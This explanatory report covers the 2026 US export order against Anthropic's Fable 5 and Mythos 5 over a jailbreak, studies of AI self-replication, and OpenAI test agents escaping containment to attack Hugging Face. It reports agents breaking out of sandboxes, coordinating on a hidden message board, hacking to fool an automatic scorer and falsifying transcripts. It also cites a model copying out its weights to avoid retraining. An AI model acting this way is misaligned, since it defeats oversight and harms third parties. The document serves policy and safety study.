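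Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the ban covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect at once, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too.

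Two weeks later Lutnick wrote in a second letter that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for some users (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). The letter restored access to Mythos 5 for certain partners and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls.

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
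|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Customers worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | Customers worldwide, with tighter safeguards | Approved US organisations at first, while Anthropic and the government discussed other partners |

### What Anthropic changed in return

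The government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the government on an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. The new classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

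A 99% success rate is less secure than it sounds if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through may be too vague to help an attacker. But because some do get through, Anthropic also watches for suspicious patterns and keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days.

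The change caused problems for honest users. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would flag more harmless coding requests, and some customers complained that Fable now refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

Anthropic also promised to give the government more access to its future models and their safeguards before release, to provide staff and computing power to help test them, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Nobody had agreed on such a scale in June, so the company and the government had no common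 way to judge the Amazon report.

### How using a model became an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers American export rules. These cover physical goods such as chips, as well as software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item. A company that emails a controlled design to someone abroad is exporting technology.

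A company can also export without anything leaving the country. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a Californian company shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so Linwei Ding, who had become a permanent resident before he copied Google's files, would have kept his access under the June order.

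Commerce imposed the order through an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to American chip companies, usually about specific Chinese customers. BIS had not publicly used one before to keep a product from every foreigner.

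The department cited two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where an item might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The ban applies worldwide, so it also covers people who are unlikely to work for those services, such as Canadian programmers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls it unprecedented to base a worldwide ban on the second power.

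A more basic difficulty is that someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. Since 2009, BIS had repeatedly advised that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they couldn't download it or receive its code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore considers it a stretch to call an answer a release of the model.

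The government could reply that customers can still extract some of the model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. Treating distillation more strictly would be strange, since a distiller never recovers the original weights.

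Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that the government could instead try to control dangerous answers. Information needed to build a hacking tool might count as "technology" under the rules, whether a person or a model wrote it. But Commerce didn't make that argument in the letter. It imposed the licence requirement on the two models as a whole, including harmless uses such as help with recipes and spreadsheets.

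No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it, partly because it thought Commerce had exceeded its powers. The company dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), an announcement from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. A 1979 case over the born-secret rule for nuclear data also ended before an appeal court could rule on it.

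### The rule on weights that nobody enforced

The Biden administration had already published a more conventional rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last days in January 2025. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added the weights of advanced closed-weight models to the export control list, under the number 4E091.

According to the law firm King & Spalding, the control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but excluded open-weight models. A licence would have been pointless for files that anyone could download. For closed models, the rule would have applied to a company copying weights to a data centre abroad. Because it covered only the weights, it gave the government no obvious power over foreign customers who used a model through its developer's service.

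Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it stifled innovation, and BIS never enforced it. BIS formally rescinded it only on 19 November 2026, in a new rule on chips and the data centres that rent them out. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removed the entry for weights.

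The list therefore no longer has a category for model weights. Commerce can still send another "is informed" letter, which would have a stronger legal basis if it restricted the weights themselves, since both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay treat weights as technology. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could also put models above some published level of ability into a temporary category meant for new technologies, so that every developer would know which models worried the government.

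BIS's power over remote use is still in doubt. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to such use, but it had not become law by November. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority.

### Explanations for the order

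David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case. He said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that a jailbreak could turn Fable into a working cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He argued that the company "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", so export control was a last resort. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) also quotes a senior official complaining of the company's "recklessness".

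Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was asked before a House committee in July about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government had assessed the risks of spreading the model itself, and pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Semafor, a news site, reported that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If true, this would help explain why Commerce cited a power over foreign military intelligence and aimed the order at foreigners. The Amazon jailbreak alone doesn't explain that focus, because an American could use it just as well. But Sacks blamed the jailbreak. A nationality rule is also a weak defence against a group that can use false accounts, as the distillers allegedly did.

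Officials may also have wanted to fix weaknesses in the government's own computers before foreigners could use such a model. On 11 June, the day before the order, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency, Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Anthropic and government agencies had been testing these systems together, and a US official later confirmed that Mythos had found weaknesses in them, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

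The connection with the order is inferred from the timing. Lutnick's second letter is consistent with that inference, because it restored access to American operators of critical infrastructure first. But the order named only the two new models, so Project Glasswing's foreign partners could presumably keep using Mythos Preview.

Some observers suspected that the government issued the order out of a grudge against Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The two sides were still in court over this in June, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Hostility may have made officials less willing to trust Anthropic's assurances, but it doesn't explain why the government asked OpenAI to hold back its next model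 the same month.

The jailbreak remains the best-supported explanation, mainly because the government dropped the controls once Anthropic had blocked it. The order probably banned foreigners because officials used export-control law. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thinks they chose it because it was the only tool immediately available.

### Whether the jailbreak was serious

Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, no developer could release a new one, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses.

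Anthropic's later tests support this. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same attack code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The technique therefore seems to have given an attacker very little new. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and hadn't mentioned the attack code in its statement of 12 June.

The company also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is awkward for Kessler, who had named CAISI as the government body that assesses such risks.

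The government's best argument is that a bypass that produces a minor attack today could lead to a serious one, and officials who wait for proof of serious harm will act too late. That supports a short pause while specialists check the technique, but the order had no end date. The argument also applies to any capable model with imperfect safeguards, and Anthropic says no capable model has perfect ones.

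More than 100 security experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to reverse the order. They wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that it was dangerous to take away defenders' best tools without a good reason. If other models are nearly as good, the ban would hardly slow an attacker, but defenders could also switch to those models without losing much, which weakens the experts' second claim. Anthropic, however, says Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model.

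### How well the order worked as a control

The order was very effective at stopping a model. Anthropic had kept the weights, so it could withdraw Fable from customers worldwide in one evening, which Meta could not do with LLaMA.

However, the order was poorly suited to its purpose. Its terms would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable, including the jailbreak. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users. The order also didn't restrict what Anthropic's American staff did with the models internally.

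The order barred the foreign employees who might have helped repair the safeguards, and they waited two weeks for an exemption. It made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the ban applied to its foreign staff just as it did to Chinese intelligence officers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned the firm's clients that companies also had to trace every automated tool that might be sending requests to the models for a foreign employee.

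The order could not restrict foreign developers, so users who wanted the abilities described in the Amazon report could turn to Kimi K2.7. If the US government can switch off an American model without warning, foreign governments and companies have a reason to build their own or buy one from another country, even if they never learn whether this ban was justified.

The order's secrecy is harder to defend than its speed. Commerce published neither the letter nor its reasons, and the public could read the letter only after Bloomberg obtained it four days later. Officials had good reason to withhold the details of a working jailbreak, but they could still have said which law they were using, how serious they judged the danger and what Anthropic had to do to end the ban. Kessler told Congress that "is informed" letters don't need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments,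 which review ordinary licence applications. So the public couldn't judge the decision, and other departments had no guaranteed chance to object.

Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent process set out in law. Such a process could still let officials act within hours, as long as it required them to give reasons soon afterwards and allowed the company to appeal.

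### Pressure without a second order

No second export order against an AI model had become public by November 2026. That is only moderate evidence that there wasn't one, because the letters are confidential. An order that shut down a popular model would be impossible to hide, but one that kept an unreleased model from a few foreign customers might stay secret.

The government has needed formal orders less since June. That month, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with officials approving access customer by customer. OpenAI agreed to start with a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It called this a short-term step and released the model more widely in July.

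Kessler gave the House committee a reason companies might cooperate with a voluntary scheme. He said they now knew that if they didn't follow the path in the executive order, BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". By October, Conner (2026) was calling the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether a company that followed it could also show its models to other governments.

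## Experiments on AI systems that copy themselves

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from every customer in one evening because nobody else held the weights, but it could not do the same with a model that had copied itself to other people's machines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, counts such copying as self-replication only if an AI agent copies its weights, code and supporting software without human supervision. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running programs.

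Several AI agents have copied themselves in laboratories. Agents have also broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers, but *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) still described full escape as hypothetical.

### What a copy needs

To survive on its own, a copy needs weights, computers powerful enough to run them, and money or stolen access to keep those computers available. It also has to keep running through software crashes and attempts to remove it.

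Researchers can test each of these abilities separately. Failure at a necessary step is reassuring if the agent can't find a way round it, because the agent then can't complete the whole process. Separate tests are also safer, because nobody has to release a self-copying program. UK AISI ran its tests on isolated computers and, where it could, simulated outside services such as cloud companies and payment processors.

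Success at separate steps is less informative. If replication took eight steps and an agent managed each one 90% of the time, it would complete all eight in

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

of attempts. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that combining the relevant abilities, over long periods and in real environments, was beyond the systems of the time.

### Breaking in and copying

Three months later Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, combined the steps in a laboratory. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes over 1,000 runs in which an agent had to break into another machine and start a working copy of a model there, with no help after the first instruction. The table gives the results for the first target.

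| Model | Runs attempted | Runs refused | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 4 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 3 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 42 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 46 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 77 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 11 | 33% |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 15% of its runs and the larger Qwen model in 7%. But the Qwen models refused inconsistently, depending partly on how the researchers worded the task, so a determined user could probably avoid many refusals.

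The researchers had the Claude and GPT models install Qwen's weights rather than copy themselves, because the models' own weights stay on their developers' servers. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to get its weights past Anthropic's defences. The Qwen models copied their own weights, which Alibaba publishes.

The Claude models improved very quickly between Opus 4, released in May 2025, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The older models struggled with copying themselves rather than with breaking in. Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 of its attempts but got a copy working in only six. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 attempts and got a copy working in 29. Both companies have since released stronger models, so these rates may already understate what an agent can do.

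In a separate demonstration, each copy of the smaller Qwen model attacked the next machine in a line. Starting from Canada, the chain reached the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. This shows that a chain is possible but doesn't show how often one would succeed. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second stage and 6% at the third. With a single attempt at each stage, the chance of completing all three would be

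0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.1%.

A real agent could try again after failing, as long as nobody had noticed it.

The test was easy in several ways. Palisade's researchers built the targets themselves, gave each a single weakness and no layers of defence, and told the agent which machine to attack. Every target also had chips capable of running the model. The agents never had to find such machines on the open internet, and Air and colleagues think that finding them is probably the main obstacle to replication there.

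### Small models on household devices

In October 2026 Anthropic reported tests of whether a copy could run without data-centre chips. The experiments used internet-connected household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes, which often have poor security. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in tests that Anthropic had simplified by removing some of the security steps.

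WAM's *Anthropic warns AI models could soon self-replicate* (2026) reports Anthropic's forecast that small models could match this result by the end of the year if they kept improving at their historical rate. Small models that carry their own weights from device to device might follow soon after. This forecast is an extrapolation, and a model that passed the simplified test would still have to get past the security steps that Anthropic removed from it.

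### The Fudan study

Researchers had been testing these abilities for some time before Palisade did. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, at the Alignment Research Center, built four simple agents to study what they called "autonomous replication and adaptation". By late 2024, OpenAI and Google were reporting that their own models posed little risk of it.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two much weaker open-weight models had already crossed this "red line". They told each model to replicate itself in ten trials. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, succeeded in 50% of them and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, in 90%, according to a press report reposted on SoylentNews. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance.

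Critics usually object that the models had direct access to their own files. According to Živě.cz's *AI se umí zduplikovat!*, they could run commands on the machine that stored them, so they didn't have to steal weights, break into anything or pay for a server. They still had to work out which files they consisted of and how to get a second copy running, and one attempt ended when the agent restarted the computer, which switched it off. The study therefore shows that a model can install software without help, which matters less for control than the researchers' phrase "early signal for rogue AIs" suggests.

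The same group tested more systems in Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves, including some with only 14 billion weights, which can run on a personal computer.

### RepliBench

In April 2025, Black and colleagues at the AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which breaks replication into 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, copying weights out of a protected system, starting a copy on new computers and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best of the five frontier models tested, scoring above 50% on 15 of the 20 families.

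The scoring was generous, because a model had ten tries at each task and needed only one success. An agent that succeeds on just 6.7% of its tries would still reach

1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 50%.

This suits a test meant to give early warning, and it makes the models' failures more convincing. The models could rent cloud computers and copy model weights from systems with simple security. They struggled to pass companies' identity checks on customers and to set up copies that kept running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

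*SOCK* (2025), a later benchmark that scores copying and persistence separately, also found persistence difficult, partly because models lost track of earlier information.

The Fudan and RepliBench results conflict less than they seem to, since Fudan tested an easy version of the whole process and RepliBench tested harder versions of its parts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) bases its assessment on two studies from 2025, rating the second Fudan study as making autonomous replication "weakly plausible" and RepliBench as making it "weakly implausible". The best score on TakeOverBench's *RepliBench* page is still Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 68%, with no update in 13 months, so the benchmark's reassuring conclusion is about models that developers have since surpassed.

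In December 2025, the institute reported that the success rate in its controlled replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute still thought models of that time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their formal rules on autonomous replication. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety policy originally treated this ability as a reason for stronger safeguards, but version 3.0 dropped it from the list of abilities that trigger them. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release. Anthropic evidently still studies the risk, but its policy doesn't automatically require it to act on the results.

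### Whether a model would try

The agents in the Palisade and Fudan experiments copied models because researchers told them to. Evidence on what models do without being told to is mixed, and most of it comes from artificial situations. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. In a 2025 study, over half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running.

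The AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts by models to copy themselves in its tests. Current models may have no lasting tendency to do so, and may try only in particular circumstances. This is somewhat reassuring about accidents, but not about crime, because a person can instruct a model to copy itself. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known attacks than about AI getting out of control on its own.

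### Chips and rent

A copy also needs hardware to run on. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two high-end data-centre chips, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent in May 2026. The smaller one needs a single, older chip, which cost $1 to $2 an hour.

Agents have a poor record of earning that kind of money. An early Claude agent that ran the vending machines in Anthropic's offices lost "quite a bit of money", partly because employees kept scamming it, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. A more recent attempt went slightly better. A software developer told a Gemini agent that its owner had died, and claims that it then earned about $5 in 30 hours by entering online contests, as OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* reports. Nobody has verified this, but even if it is true, the agent made

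$5 ÷ 30 hours ≈ $0.17 an hour,

between a sixth and a twelfth of the rent for the smaller Qwen model. It stopped working when the developer cut off its internet and cloud access.

An AI system that runs on stolen computers doesn't have to pay for computing power. Researchers from Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere have built a prototype virus that runs its AI model on the machines it takes over, according to the newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Fadilpašić's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (2026) reports that a malicious agent hijacked other people's poorly protected models to mine cryptocurrency. Anthropic spread one model across 15 cheap TV boxes, where it ran slowly, according to Playtech.ro's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*. Frontier models are far bigger than anything likely to work that way, so a copy running on stolen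 household devices would probably be much less capable than the models people worry about most.

The best place for a large model to find chips may be inside an AI company. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks unauthorised copying could be more likely where servers and software for running powerful models are already in place, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*. A copy there wouldn't need to rent chips, and it might be hard to pick out among thousands of legitimate copies. But the company would own the machines and could turn them off.

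### Whether anyone could shut the copies down

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, believes that a rogue AI will soon be impossible to switch off because it could copy itself to thousands of computers in many countries. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, doubts this. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he compares Palisade's targets to "soft jelly" and says that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would attract attention.

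At 1 gigabit per second, the larger Qwen model would take about 16 minutes to transfer. An ordinary company with decent monitoring should notice the transfer. But a company that owns suitable chips probably works with AI models and regularly moves files of this size, so O'Reilly's argument is weakest for the machines best suited to running a copy.

Much of the disagreement comes down to how many new copies each copy makes before somebody removes it. If it makes n attempts in that time and a fraction p of them succeed, it leaves n × p successors on average. The population grows only if that number is above one. Air and colleagues say each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. At one attempt an hour, a copy would have 240 attempts and would need to succeed in more than

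1 ÷ 240 ≈ 0.4%

of them. If defenders usually found it within five hours, it would need more than 20%. Palisade's agents often did better than that, but against targets with no real defences. Nobody has published a success rate for well-defended machines.

The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Palisade's public simulator produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours using the rates for Opus 4.6. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and the researchers call the result an upper limit. It implies the number of copies doubling about every 53 minutes. Another 12 hours at that pace would give 169 million copies, but suitable, badly protected servers would surely run out long before then. The simulator also seems to assume that each copy attacks as well as Opus 4.6, although the copies in the experiment were Qwen models.

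People who expect an uncontrollable spread usually have stronger future models in mind. Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly behaved agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, also argues that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. Such forecasts assume that attackers' abilities will improve faster than defences. Defenders will have strong models too, usually with far more computing power, but they will need to protect millions of neglected devices whose owners may never install an update.

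The LessWrong discussion *personality self replicators* describes agents that copy only their instructions and software, and send their questions to a commercial model. These copies are small and need no powerful chips, so they could spread more easily than a set of weights. They would also be much easier to stop, because the model's developer could close their accounts. But the developer would first have to distinguish them from ordinary customers, and the agents could switch to an open-weight model hosted by someone else.

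## OpenAI's unreleased models and the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. Unlike the agents in the self-replication experiments, they attacked a real company. They ran on models that OpenAI was still testing internally, and OpenAI didn't realise the agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

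The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Few people outside the company could have known it existed.

### Who knew, and when

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it tested them without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. Containment failed, and the agents reached the internet and other organisations' computers.

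In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 passwords and other secrets on OpenAI's own systems.

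Most of the dates in this table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used a message board, and agents got internet access they weren't supposed to have | One team at OpenAI |
| 18 June | OpenAI's models accessed an Australian Medicare portal | Nobody at OpenAI until August |
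| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the message board | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents caused an outage | The security team, which did not grasp the wider problem |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected an unknown intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach | The public, but not whose agents were involved |
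| 20 July | OpenAI connected its models to the attack | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI published a statement | Everyone |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its full account, and METR and Redwood published theirs | Everyone |

When Hugging Face announced the breach, it had already informed the police but did not know which model had powered the attack. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

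For most of this period OpenAI did not know what had happened, and it went public within about a day of finding out. But some of its employees had seen warning signs weeks earlier. The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although another team had seen it in May. OpenAI wrote in its technical report, as quoted by Axios, that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its summary, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have" done so.

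OpenAI's first account also needed correcting. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called the prototype a "pre-release model", but a week later the company said it had never planned to release the model. It also said at first that the agents had broken in to get the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already generate the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

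### The Medicare portal

In its 28 July update, OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face. It did not yet know that on 18 June its models had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

Those twelve weeks include two delays. OpenAI did not know about the intrusion from June until August, so it could not have told anyone. It then took between ten days and six weeks to inform the government, depending on when in August it found out. A company needs some time to confirm what happened, but until it reports the intrusion, the owner of the affected system has little reason to look for it.

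The 28 July update may have been honest, since it compared severity and did not rule out smaller incidents, but it was a poor guide to what OpenAI's models had done. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, notes that another case came out through journalism, when Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May.

### Models that never reach a release date

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, often before or without a public release. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in 2023.

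Many checks on AI models are tied to their release. Companies usually publish a model's test results when they launch it, and outside researchers can then start looking for faults. The US government's voluntary reviews also take place shortly before release. Checks like these may never apply to a model that a company doesn't plan to release.

Such a model can still be more dangerous than a public one. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models often have access to training systems, security controls and other models' weights, and that staff may use versions without the usual safeguards. They also expect companies to become less willing to sell models that speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit. The gap between the models a company has and those the public knows about could therefore widen.

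A rule covering only unreleased models would have missed part of the July case. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack with its safeguards reduced, and OpenAI released that model widely the same month. Delaney and colleagues therefore count a released model as internal if the company's staff use it with fewer safeguards or more access.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internal deployment by the work a model does, such as research, writing training code or evaluating other models. This definition covers released models too, but arguably not the July prototype, which was taking a test rather than doing the company's work. A regulator would probably do better to cover any sufficiently capable model as soon as its developer lets it run programs.

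### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must not make misleading statements about whether they comply (Fortune, 2026). The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their own models. A developer's framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model evades its oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the developer must send a summary of any assessment of those risks to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a secure portal for submitting these summaries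 confidentially.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standard for disclosures and only required companies to explain whether and how they managed such risks. A company could therefore comply with a short summary of a weak assessment.

Developers must also tell the office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the July attack fell outside this duty because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack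 "did not meet the threshold".

KQED is clearly right about three of the four kinds of incident in the statute. Two involve death or injury, from tampering with a model's weights or from losing control of a model, and the attack physically hurt nobody. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and nothing suggests that the attack caused damage on that scale.

The remaining kind is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exception applies only to evaluations designed to elicit such deception, and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, not deception. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them.

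That looks much like deceiving the developer, but the falsification was small-scale, and the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than OpenAI's security staff. The law also doesn't define how much extra risk is "material". Snow gave the state's view 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their findings, so he may not have considered the falsified transcripts.

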